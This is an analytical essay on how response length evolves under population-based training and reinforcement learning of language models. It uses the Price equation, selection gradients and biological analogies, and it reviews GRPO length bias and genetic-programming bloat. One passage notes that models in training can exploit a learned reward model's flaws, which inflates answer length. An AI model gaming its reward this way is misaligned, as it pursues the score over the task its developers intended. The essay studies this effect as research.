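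Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, divides the selection gradient into two links, the effect of a trait on some kind of performance and the effect of performance on reproduction. In his example, a snake's jaw bones determine how large a prey it can swallow. Biologists can measure the first link in a laboratory, but measuring the second requires following snakes in the wild, which is much harder. The difficulty is reversed in PBT, where the code and logs show how score affects copying, but the effect of length on score needs research.

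In the example, regressing accuracy on length gives a slope of 250 / 15,000 points per token, or about 1.67 points per 100 tokens. Regressing copy number on accuracy gives a slope of 0.3 per point. The product of the two slopes is 0.005 descendants per token, and multiplying that by the variance of length gives 75 tokens. By this calculation the whole selection term could be an effect of length, whereas the earlier calculation classed all of it as indirect. The two results are compatible because the earlier calculation held accuracy fixed, which removed any effect that length has through accuracy. The new calculation is right only if adding 100 tokens actually raises accuracy by about 1.67 points.

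### Two worlds with the same table

Two situations could have produced the results in the table of eight models. In the first, longer reasoning raises accuracy. The models differ in response length because of chance events early in training, and those that write more have more room to try alternatives and catch mistakes. Every 100 extra tokens add 1.67 points of accuracy on average, and other differences between the models account for the remaining variation.

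In the second world, a better learning rate raises both accuracy and length. Models 1 and 2 train at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, models 3 and 4 at 3 × 10⁻⁵, models 5 and 6 at 4 × 10⁻⁵, and models 7 and 8 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Each increase in the rate adds two points of accuracy and, on average, 100 tokens, but the extra tokens do not improve accuracy.

```
World 1:   length ---> accuracy ---> copying

World 2:   learning rate ---> accuracy ---> copying
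                 |
                 +----------> length
```

The accuracies, lengths and copy numbers are identical in the two worlds, so everything calculated from them is too, including the selection term, the gradients and the product of Arnold's two links. In the second world that product is still 0.005 descendants per token, but it does not describe an effect of length. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* gives an example of the same problem, in which an animal's weight equals the amount of rainfall and its reproduction equals the square of the rainfall. Reproduction then equals the square of weight and rises steeply with it, but fattening the animal would not increase its reproduction.

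The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction in 1984 that fits these two worlds. Sober (2010) restates it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. There is *selection for* a trait if having it causes greater reproductive success, and *selection of* a trait if its bearers reproduce more, whatever the cause. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. There was selection for pumping but only selection of thumping, because an animal with a silent heart would have done just as well. Sober also explained the idea with a toy, described in *From Toys to Games*, that contains balls of different sizes and colours and four platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they do so because of their size rather than their colour.

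In the first world there is selection for longer answers, even though the program never measures length. Sober's definition requires only that length be a cause of copying, whether directly or through any number of steps. In the second world there is selection of longer answers, and length is a by-product.

In both worlds, length is reinforced without being rewarded. The difference between them matters most when somebody tries to make the answers shorter. Cutting 100 tokens from every answer lowers accuracy by 1.67 points in the first world but doesn't affect it in the second. The second kind of link may also be less stable, because if the program later found a setting that improved accuracy without adding tokens, copying would spread that setting and length could then stop growing.

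A third possibility is that accuracy affects length, for instance if a capable model finds the solution quickly and stops while a weaker one keeps trying. On its own, this would lead more accurate models to give shorter responses.

### Routes from length to copying

Length could affect copying in several ways in Xu and colleagues' system. These are inferences from the system's design, and Xu and colleagues did not test any of them.

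Longer reasoning may help a model solve puzzles, as in the first world. A Sudoku solver, for example, benefits from trying a number, finding a conflict and going back, which favours longer answers up to some length. This can't be the only influence on length, though, because in the 16-learner run the answers quickly became shorter than the starting model's and accuracy kept improving afterwards.

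The length limits penalize long answers. Truncated answers score zero on Enigmata. Gaia2 also has time limits, and an attempt fails if the model spends 1,800 seconds generating text or if generation stalls for 300 seconds. An extra 100 tokens should therefore affect the score of a model that often writes close to the limit much more than the score of one that writes 600 tokens. Score probably rises gently with length and then drops steeply, so a straight line would fit the relation poorly.

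Long answers also slow down training, which puts a model at a disadvantage in comparisons at equal running time. Xu and colleagues run the validation tests on the same GPUs as the training, so the tests slow the training down too, and a model that writes long answers loses time in both. This disadvantage accumulates over hours, so it depends on how long the model's answers were earlier in the run. The length just before copying is only a rough substitute for that history.

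Response length could also affect selection without changing the score, because the system can force a replacement after 2.5 hours without a new test result, or 4 hours on Gaia2. The program also leaves a learner out of a comparison if its latest eligible result is more than two hours behind on both of the system's clocks. Extremely long answers could cause such delays, and the resulting selection on length would count as direct even with the score in the regression. But test results on Enigmata normally arrive about every 0.4 hours, so answers would have to become many times slower to cause these delays.

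Effects along these routes can partly cancel one another. In *Path Analyses of Selection*, Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) describe a study of wild radish that used *path analysis* to trace how a flower's traits affected the number of seeds it fathered. The method multiplies the coefficients along each route and then adds the products. Producing more pollen grains had a small negative direct effect, but it also attracted small bees, and the total indirect effect through pollinators was large and positive.

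Suppose that in the eight models, 100 extra tokens of reasoning add 2.5 points of accuracy, while truncation takes away 1 point and slower training takes away half a point. The net effect is 1 point per 100 tokens. The slope in the table is 1.67 points per 100 tokens, so common causes such as the learning rate must account for the remaining 0.67. Of the 75 tokens in the selection term, 45 would then come from the effect of length on the score, and 30 would be a by-product. A real population could easily have a similar mixture.

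The sampling temperature during tests is a plausible common cause, because copying this setting can alter both accuracy and length in the tests without changing the weights. Xu and colleagues repeated one experiment, on the Nemotron mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks, with the test temperature fixed. The population averaged 58.60%, compared with 60.57% and 59.76% in two ordinary runs with different random seeds. This gap of 1.2 to 2 points suggests that changing the temperature helps a little, although the two ordinary runs also differ by 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues do not report the effect on length.

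### Missing traits and traits that are too similar

Whether selection counts as direct depends on which traits are in the regression. With length as the only trait, β_z is 75 / 15,000 = 0.005, and all 75 tokens count as direct selection on length. When accuracy is added to the regression, all 75 count as indirect selection. According to Stinchcombe and colleagues, gradients separate direct from indirect selection correctly only if the regression includes all the correlated traits that are under selection.

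In PBT, though, adding the score tells us only what we already know from the code. It is more useful to regress the score on length and possible common causes of both. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of red deer, notes that a regression may include features of the environment that ultimately cause a trait and reproduction to vary together. For language models, these features include the hyperparameters, which the system records.

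In the second world, regressing accuracy on both learning rate and length gives a coefficient of two points per learning-rate step and zero for length. Models 1 and 2, for example, differ by 100 tokens in length but have the same learning rate and the same accuracy. In the first world, if learning rate were unrelated to both accuracy and length, the coefficient for length would stay at 1.67 points per 100 tokens. The data can therefore distinguish the two worlds if the researcher has identified the right common cause and the log includes it.

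There are too many candidate predictors to include them all in the regression. On Enigmata, the program can change 35 settings that control how often each kind of puzzle appears in training, as well as the learning rate and many other settings. With only eight models, a regression with seven predictors and an intercept fits any data perfectly. Pooling data from many rounds of copying helps, but researchers must still choose a few predictors and justify the choice.

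Some important traits, such as the habit of checking arithmetic, are not settings. Checking could take the place of the learning rate in the second world, except that the extra tokens are part of the checking itself. Removing padding from such a model's answers would not reduce accuracy, but removing the checks would. Length may therefore have no single effect here, and it would help to count the tokens used for checking separately from the rest.

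Adding more traits can also make the result less stable. Kingsolver and Schemske report a reanalysis of data on pentatomid bugs, the family to which Lande and Arnold's bugs belong. With four traits in the regression, only forewing length had a significant gradient. With seven, forewing length no longer did, but two measurements of the scutellum, a plate on the insect's back, did. The results of a second method, which also estimated the bugs' overall size, changed with the choice of traits too.

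One difficulty is that body measurements tend to rise and fall together. In *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987) list extreme correlation between traits among the main problems for the method, along with unmeasured influences on reproduction. Accuracy and length in the example have a correlation of 0.91. In an ordinary regression, a correlation that high makes the standard errors of both coefficients about two and a half times as large as they would be with uncorrelated traits. For example, the swap between models 4 and 6 changed each by 100 tokens and moved the direct part from 0 to 23 tokens.

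If accuracy and length were perfectly correlated, no regression could separate them. For example, if every extra point of accuracy came with exactly 50 extra tokens, a gradient of 0.3 per point of accuracy and zero for length would fit the data exactly as well as a gradient of zero for accuracy and 0.006 per token. Any mixture of the two would fit equally well.

In their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued from cases like this that there cannot be selection for one of two traits without selection for the other if the same organisms always have both. Hearts that pump also thump, for example, and they held that nothing in a mindless process picks out the pumping. Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that causes can differ even where the traits always occur together. Fodor and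 Piattelli-Palmarini accept that someone who gets drunk on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient was responsible by trying each without the other. Sober says that biologists do the same when they disable one of two linked genes. His reply seems right, and it applies to language models too. If two traits are perfectly correlated in a training log, the log cannot show which one matters, but there is still an answer, and deliberately changing one of the traits could reveal it.

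### Lessons from forty years of fieldwork

*Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews the hundreds of field studies prompted by Lande and Arnold's method. The studies found that selection in nature is often strong. A survey of published gradients put the average at 0.16, so an individual one standard deviation above the mean in some trait has 16% more offspring than average. The corresponding figure for accuracy among the eight models is 67%, as expected when a program replaces a quarter of the population at once.

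The studies had more difficulty establishing causes. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw proposed treating every selection gradient as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it, and Svensson agrees that statistics alone cannot establish which traits are causes. Svensson also describes Lande and Arnold's regression as one causal diagram among many, in which every trait has its own arrow to reproduction and no trait affects another. Response length and accuracy don't fit this diagram if length affects accuracy.

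An animal's general condition is a common source of false results in field studies. A healthy, well-fed male bird may grow a long tail and also attract many females, even if the females pay no attention to tails. Biologists can add condition to the regression as another trait when they can measure it. Malte Andersson went further with long-tailed widowbirds and changed the length of their tails by cutting and gluing. Males with lengthened tails attracted more mates, which showed that tail length affected mating success in this species.

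Language models in training vary in something like condition, because reinforcement learning can go wrong and ruin a model, as happened to the independent learners of Xu and colleagues that started from poor hyperparameters. A ruined model scores badly and may also write answers of an unusual length, breaking off early or rambling until it reaches the limit. When the program replaces it, the average length can change a great deal, but length isn't necessarily why it failed. It would be sensible to repeat the analysis without the ruined models to see how much of the selection term remains.

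Selection on a trait also depends on the environment. In Svensson's example of a vole population, predation by birds selects for small bodies and crowding selects for large ones. For response length, the environment includes the token limit, the difficulty of the puzzles and the rule for comparing models. A selection gradient measured under a limit of 24,576 tokens might have the opposite sign under a limit of 4,000.

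The biologist Alan Grafen raised a different objection in 1988, that the regression detects selection in progress, while most biologists want to know what a trait is good for. If every model already wrote answers of the best possible length, length would have no selection term, even though longer or shorter answers would lower the score. Svensson replies that a best length implies selection against departures in either direction, which Lande and Arnold's method can detect with squared terms. This works only while some models still depart from the best length. Late in a run, when copying has made the models similar, a flat regression is weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

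Dobson, Pick and colleagues, in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, propose a partial check on causation for populations measured repeatedly. If a trait affects reproduction, the slope of reproduction on the trait should be the same whether one compares different individuals or the same individual at different times. Unequal slopes suggest a common cause. The same reasoning can apply to length and accuracy. In the second world, a model's learning rate stays constant between changes of settings, so its answers could become longer or shorter from one test to the next without a matching change in accuracy. One would first have to subtract the trend that all the models share, since training can raise both length and accuracy over time. Equal slopes would still not prove that length affects accuracy, because a common cause might vary both between models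 and over time.

Dobson and colleagues also distinguish *hard selection*, in which success depends on an individual's own trait value, from *soft selection*, in which it depends on how that value compares with those of others nearby. Copying in PBT is soft, since copy number averages 1 in every round however long the answers become. Pooling the raw lengths from several rounds therefore makes selection look weaker than it was. If a second round repeated the example with every answer 110 tokens longer, the slope of copy number on length would fall from 0.005 to about 0.0042. Subtracting each round's average length before pooling restores the slope to 0.005.

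## Length changes during each model's own training

Each model trains by itself between rounds of copying, and any resulting change in the length of its answers counts as transmission bias. In the eight-model example, this change was +35 tokens. But reinforcement learning is also a form of selection, because each weight update makes a model's high-reward answers more probable and its other answers less probable. If the high-reward answers also tend to be long, mean length rises even if the reward has no length term. Transmission bias can therefore also include the effect of indirect selection on length.

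### Selection among one model's answers

Take one model and one prompt. The model gives answer y with probability π(y), and the answer has length L(y). Its *advantage*, A(y), is its reward minus the average reward of the model's answers to that prompt. An idealised update multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the advantage:

π′(y) = π(y) exp(ηA(y)) / E[exp(ηA)]

Here η is the step size, and E is the average over the model's answers before the update. Dividing by the average factor makes the new probabilities sum to 1. According to *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), this update gives the best trade-off between raising the expected reward and staying close to the old probabilities.

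Let v stand for exp(ηA) / E[exp(ηA)]. It plays the same part for answers as copy number does for models, and it also averages 1. Each answer now counts v times as much as before, so the same steps as for models give

ΔL̄ = E(vL) − E(L) = Cov(v, L)

There is no transmission term here, because the update changes how often the model gives each answer but leaves the answer's length fixed. When η is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA, so the change in mean length is approximately η Cov(A, L).

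Suppose a model gives four answers to a puzzle equally often, and only the two longer ones are correct. With η = 0.2, one update has this effect:

| Length (tokens) | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −0.5 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 400 | 0 | −0.5 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 600 | 1 | +0.5 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 800 | 1 | +0.5 | 25% | 27.5% |

Mean length rises from 500 to about 520 tokens, although the reward doesn't depend on length. The approximation gives the same increase, 0.2 × 100 = 20 tokens, where 100 is the covariance of advantage and length. A second update brings the total increase to about 40 tokens, as much as training added to the answers of models 7 and 8. If the two shorter answers had been correct, mean length would have fallen by 20 tokens.

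With further updates, the wrong answers disappear and mean length approaches 700 tokens. It stops there because the 600-token and 800-token answers earn the same reward, so their probabilities stay equal. A bonus for length would have pushed the mean towards 800. If length keeps growing after the reward has levelled off, that therefore suggests a cause other than long answers being correct.

For one idealised update in every model, the population equation becomes

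Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Cov(v, L))

The inner covariance is calculated across one model's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Frank applies the Price equation recursively in this way to learning at several levels.

Selection among answers can also create the differences between models that copying later acts on. If a second model starts with the same four answers but trains with η = 0.4, one update raises its accuracy to 60% and its mean length to 540 tokens, compared with 55% and 520 for the first model. A program that copies the more accurate model will then also spread longer answers. Differences in learning rate could therefore produce the correlation between accuracy and length in the table of eight models.

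### Answers to the same prompt

Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, prove the same identity for a controller that steers a language model through steps such as drafting, checking and revising. Only the final result earns a reward, but the controller will still check its work more often if attempts that included checks received more weight. Yi and Song prove this for an idealised reweighting of recorded attempts and test the trained controller separately.

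They also show that a behaviour can become more common even if it is associated with lower reward across all tasks combined. This can easily happen with length. Suppose that answers to easy prompts average 200 tokens and are correct 80% of the time, while answers to hard prompts average 1,000 tokens and are correct 20% of the time. Over the whole set, long answers are mostly wrong. But if correct answers to each prompt are 50 tokens longer than wrong ones, an update with η = 0.2 lengthens the answers to both kinds of prompt by 1.6 tokens. Predicting the change therefore requires the length and reward of each answer, grouped by prompt. A plot of accuracy against length for the whole training set could suggest the wrong direction of change.

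### From the idealised update to a real network

Natural gradient ascent produces the idealised update when every possible answer has its own adjustable number. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives this update and notes that it matches an older algorithm called multiplicative weights. Ordinary gradient ascent produces a different update because it measures the size of a step by how much the adjustable numbers change, rather than how much the probabilities change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the ordinary update for a mixture of fixed behaviours. The step for each behaviour is proportional to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common behaviours get larger adjustments than rare ones with the same advantage.

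This can reverse the effect on length. Suppose a model gives a correct 400-token answer half the time, a correct 1,100-token answer a tenth of the time, and a wrong 500-token answer the rest of the time. The correct answers average 517 tokens, so a small idealised update raises mean length slightly. But ordinary gradient ascent mostly strengthens the common 400-token answer, so mean length falls at first.

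A language model doesn't have a separate number for each answer anyway. The same weights produce all of its answers, so an update based on one prompt changes the answers to others. In a small step of gradient ascent, each weight moves by the learning rate times the slope of the reward with respect to that weight. The resulting change in some other property of the network, such as its mean length on a set of test prompts, is

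change in length ≈ learning rate × Σ (slope of length × slope of reward)

where the sum runs over all the weights. This sum takes the place of the covariance. In a population, length rises with reward because the models with high reward have longer answers. In a single network, it rises because the same weights affect both.

For example, suppose that raising one weight by 1 would raise the average reward on algebra problems by 0.02 and lengthen the model's Sudoku answers by 50 tokens. With a learning rate of 10 (unrealistically large, but convenient), one training step on algebra raises the weight by 0.2 and adds 10 tokens to the Sudoku answers. The model may never have trained on Sudoku, and its long Sudoku answers may be no more accurate than its short ones. The covariance measured on the test prompts would then be zero, but length on those prompts would still rise.

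Frank describes both kinds of learning with one formula, in which change equals a force scaled by a metric, plus bias and noise. In a population, the metric is the matrix of variances and covariances among traits. As the population narrows to a single point, the regression slopes that make up the force become ordinary gradients, and the learning algorithm determines the metric instead. Many training programs also use momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one, and Frank counts this as bias. Momentum could keep length rising for a while after long answers have stopped earning more reward. Like the Price equation, the formula cannot predict the size of any of its parts.

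### Rewards that favour length

In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model's answers grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work, but answers can also grow because the reward favours length, because correct answers happen to be long, or because the update rule treats long answers differently.

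The oldest of these explanations concerns learned reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. A model in training can exploit a reward model's flaws, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that this can make answers rapidly grow much longer. A program that checks whether the final answer is right does not reward length itself.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with a checking program and models trained with a learned reward model on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The starting model averaged 668 tokens per answer, and models trained with a checking program averaged 434 to 440. With a learned reward model, the average depended on the training prompts: 400 tokens after training on mathematics, 665 after mathematics and chat, and 729 after chat alone. On mathematics problems, every trained model averaged between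 433 and 557 tokens, near the starting model's 466. The learned reward therefore made answers longer than the starting model's only in some circumstances.

A reward can also favour length unintentionally. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model finds the first mistake in a wrong answer, and the student can receive credit for the tokens before it. With full credit, the student can earn more by lengthening the part before the mistake. Average length rose to 1,959 tokens, compared with 1,506 when that part earned no extra credit, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. With half credit, the average was 1,481 tokens, so the problem appeared only with full credit.

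*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports more extreme changes in length. Answers shrank almost to nothing when the reward graded only the result. When it also graded the reasoning, they grew without limit unless the reward included a length penalty.

Someone who finds length growing in a PBT run should therefore check which behaviors the reward function rewards, even if "length" doesn't appear in the code. For example, giving credit for each correct step may well effectively reward writing more steps.

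### Correct answers that happen to be long

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the idealised update lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer on average. *Cliff* reaches the same condition in a different way for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind DeepSeek's model. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

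A model ends an answer with a special end token. Reinforcing a long answer raises the probability of many tokens that continue the answer and only one that ends it. *Cliff* sums these effects over a group of answers and finds that the total is proportional to the average length of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. This total equals the covariance of advantage and length multiplied by the number of answers in the group. *Cliff* concludes that GRPO only amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the model's own answers already have. However, the derivation omits the division by answer length in GRPO's original formula.

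The link between length and correctness can be positive or negative. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with the same method on different collections of problems. Its answers became much shorter when it trained on a broad collection of questions about images, but longer when they added a set of harder mathematics problems. They attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics needs. This fits the covariance account, though they don't report the lengths of correct and wrong answers that would confirm it.

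Answers often get shorter in other settings too. In *LORE* (2025), a model's answers got shorter as it learned to judge whether products match a search query. The task takes only a few steps of reasoning, so there was little to gain from longer answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median length fell for two models trained with a checker, both when the rewards were accurate and when they contained some random errors. These cases show that reinforcement learning has no general tendency to lengthen answers.

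When answers from a single model are compared, the shorter ones are often more likely to be correct. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to 500 mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in the third and fourth tenths, counting from the shortest, but only 44.4% of the time in the longest tenth. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest tenth was only a few points below its best. This comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so part of the drop could come from difficulty. But *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found that longer answers to the same problem were also less often correct. In a model with this pattern, the idealised update would shorten answers.

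A token limit strengthens this effect, because answers that reach it usually score zero. Suppose the limit in the four-answer example is 700 tokens. The longest answer then stops at 700 and counts as wrong, and one update adds only 6 tokens instead of 20. If answers often reach the limit, length can fall.

Even when length and correctness are linked within one model, training doesn't necessarily settle on the most accurate length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes a four-billion-parameter model that, after training without a length penalty, wrote over 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5% on a mathematics competition. The best version trained with a penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. The covariance compares only answers that the model currently gives, and a model trained to be brief may have learned to reason well at lengths where the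 model trained without a penalty cannot.

As length increased, the model's most frequent answer to each problem was right more often, but its individual answers varied more, so this benefit is not reflected in the average score. A selection score based on a majority vote over several attempts could therefore favour longer answers than a score based on single attempts would, even with the same training reward.

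In many runs, the cause of the length change is unknown. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training on legal and financial questions in which answers grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900. This happened with every grader tried, so a quirk of one grader is an unlikely cause. The graders could still all be biased toward long answers, or the longer answers could be more complete, and the paper does not determine which. In another of its runs, mean length fell from 808 tokens to about one.

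### Update rules that favour length

In its original form, GRPO divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens. Each token of an 800-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 200-token one, so the model learns to prefer long answers among the wrong ones. Among correct answers it learns to prefer short ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

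The effect on overall length depends on how these two tendencies balance. In the idealised update, dividing by length replaces A with A/L. If we also multiply by the mean length, to keep the size of the update comparable, the four-answer example gains about 28 tokens instead of 20.

But suppose length has nothing to do with correctness, and the model gives correct and wrong answers of 200 and 800 tokens, all four kinds equally often. After one update, the division has raised the average length of wrong answers to about 530 tokens and lowered that of correct ones to about 475, while the overall mean hardly moves from 500.

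This result conflicts with a common explanation of why hard problems produce long answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard questions lead to more wrong answers, and that the division by length then pushes the model towards longer answers until it can solve most of the questions. But in the idealised update, the number of wrong answers doesn't matter by itself. If only one answer in ten is correct, its advantage is nine times the penalty on each wrong answer, which balances the nine penalties. Real training departs from the idealised update in several ways, so it could still behave as the paper describes, but the number of wrong answers alone wouldn't explain why.

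Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on a small model with a reward of 1 or 0 for mathematics problems. Length rose along with reward under both rules. Under GRPO, length kept rising after reward began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO prevented most of this further growth and made wrong answers considerably shorter. One would expect this pattern if part of the growth came from correct answers being longer and part from the update rule. The test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, though, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts.

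They also inspected five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method whose formula does not divide by length, and found that all five did so anyway. The same problem may therefore have affected earlier reports of answers growing longer under PPO.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* makes the stronger claim that, in PPO, the averaged loss is the main reason answers get longer. Its evidence, that loss fell as length rose during training on four problems, seems weak because any two quantities that change steadily over a run will be correlated. The paper also derives that one common setting of PPO favours *shorter* answers whether or not they are correct, so the direction of the bias depends on the details of the method.

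Liu, Yin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that update rules matter. They trained the same vision-language model twice, changing only the rule. The model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which handles each answer as a whole instead of token by token. The reward in both runs included the same penalty for answers near the maximum length, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

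Their explanation involves *clipping*, a safeguard that ignores parts of an update that would change the model too much. In GSPO, clipping removes whole answers, and with the usual settings it removes more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining signal comes mostly from correct answers, and among these the division by length favours short ones. GRPO keeps a better balance between correct and wrong answers, so Liu, Yin and colleagues consider its bias minor. Multiplying GSPO's signal by answer length cancels the division, which prevented the collapse in length in their experiments.

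Length also affects how GSPO corrects for answers that come from a slightly older version of the model. Training often uses such answers, so the method has to account for how much more or less probable each one has become. *ReSPO* (2026) explains that GSPO uses the average change per token for this. If every token has become 1% more probable, a 200-token answer is about 7 times as probable as before and an 800-token answer nearly 3,000 times, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. The weight therefore falls further short of the full correction as answers get longer.

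*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain in performance from replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the length bias among GRPO's known distortions, but adds that Dr. GRPO makes individual updates noisier. Developers may therefore have reasons to keep the original GRPO, so anyone studying length has to check which version a system uses.

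In population-based training, all the models usually share the same update rule, so a bias in that rule tends to move the lengths of their responses in the same direction and contributes to the transmission bias. It affects the selection term only if it lengthens some models' responses more than others', for instance because their learning rates differ. A link between length and correctness is more likely to affect both terms, because the models that learn fastest then also change most in length.

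### A test with values instead of length

The value dynamics experiments provide the closest test of selection among a model's own answers. The researcher first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a particular tendency, either a taste for risky gambles or a habit of writing insecure code. Each model then went through several rounds of the same loop:

1. The model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt.
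2. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred.
3. The model trained on the kept answers.
4. The researcher measured the tendency again on separate prompts.

Two numbers from each round were enough to predict most of the effect of the judge's choices. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the tendency among the six candidates, and the *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the tendency. Their product estimates how far the kept answers differ from the average candidate in this tendency.

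This is close to the selection term, because a covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The product leaves out the standard deviation of the weights, but that factor is near 1 here, because keeping the best two of six raises the average of bell-shaped data by about one standard deviation.

Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between kept answers and candidates (R² = 0.80). This is mostly arithmetic, because it concerns which answers the judge kept, not what the model learned from them. The more informative finding is that the model's tendency moved close to the average of the kept answers after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting that average gave a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, versus 0.128 for predicting no change.

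The researcher also forecast whole runs from measurements in the first round. The mean error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change, although that forecast is easy to beat in a loop designed to cause change. Two experiments, each run once, suggest that the measurements can also help in choosing interventions. Adding answers from the original model to a pool with little variety restored the spread and let the tendency move again. Replacing the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer reversed a run that had almost reached the top of the scale.

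The forecasts were least reliable when the correlation between a judge's preferences and risk drifted. This correlation can be present in one set of answers and absent in the next, and training keeps changing the set. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seeds, this drift caused risk to rise in some runs and fall in others. The correlation between length and correctness could drift in the same way, for example as a model learns to solve the puzzles that once required its longest answers. A covariance measured at the start of a PBT run would then be a poor predictor of how length changes later in the run.

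The experiments also used simpler training than most PBT systems do. The model imitated a few selected answers, whereas reinforcement learning also pushes a model away from bad ones. All the results come from short runs with two small models and two tendencies. Whether the same rule would predict response length is unknown.

Testing whether the Price equation predicts these length changes would take little extra work. A reinforcement learning system already generates many answers to each prompt and scores them, so it could save their lengths too. One could then calculate Cov(v, L) for each prompt, predict the change in mean length, and compare the prediction with the actual change on the training prompts and on separate ones. A consistent error on the training prompts would suggest that the update rule matters or that the idealised update is a poor approximation. If length changed more than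 predicted only on the separate prompts, the likely cause would be shared weights.

### When models design their successors

In population-based training, each model trains between copying steps and changes in a definite direction set by its reward and update rule. Harris studies a future case in which AI systems set the direction themselves, because each one designs the next.

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, and mathematical models of evolution often assume that a change is as likely as its opposite. Harris instead uses a branching tree of possible programs, in which each program designs particular successors with certain probabilities and nothing returns to an earlier design. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but not what the programs design.

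The Price equation still holds, with a second term for the average difference in response length between a system and its successors. We no longer have reason to expect this term to be small or to average out. If every system designed successors whose answers were 50 tokens longer than its own, mean length would rise by 50 tokens per generation even if all systems had the same number of successors. If people gave more resources to systems with short answers, mean length would still rise unless this selection reduced it by at least 50 tokens per generation.

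The same term can also reduce success itself. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor, and success can decline forever because there are no alternatives to select. Harris proves that success approaches the highest reachable level if we also assume that success has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants all stay the same. Ordinary PBT meets a similar condition when it copies a model's weights exactly, but the copies then keep training, and the length of their answers can change again.

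## Evidence from populations of evolving programs and models

Genetic programming breeds computer programs in much the same way that population-based training breeds neural networks. It starts with random programs, scores each one on a task, and makes the next generation from the high scorers. A program is usually a tree of instructions. In *crossover*, a child is a copy of one parent's tree with one branch replaced by a branch from another parent. In *mutation*, the branch is replaced by random new code.

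In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that programs often kept growing long after they had stopped improving, although length was not part of the score. They called this growth *bloat*. In *Controlling Bloat*, Silva (2008) explains that it uses memory and computing time on code that contributes nothing, and often stalls the search for better programs. Researchers therefore had a practical reason to ask whether selection was lengthening the programs, and by 1997 two computer scientists had applied the Price equation to the question.

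### Growth with and without selection

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, bred programs that steer an artificial ant. The ant moves on a 32 by 32 grid, where 89 food pellets lie along a twisting trail with gaps. A program can move the ant forward, turn it left or right, check for food directly ahead, and chain these steps together. The program's score is the number of pellets the ant eats in a limited time.

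*Fitness Causes Bloat* compared runs in which high scorers bred more often with runs that had no selection on score, and concluded from the difference that selection causes programs to grow. A second paper with the same title, published the same year, reports the same kind of comparison for programs that changed by mutation, and supports it with "Price's Theorem", computer scientists' name for the Price equation.

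The equation is especially informative here because crossover removes as much code as it adds, on average. The expected transmission bias for length is therefore zero, and only the selection term can move the average. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, make the connection explicit by rewriting an earlier formula for program size:

expected change in average length = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ) − Φ(ℓ))

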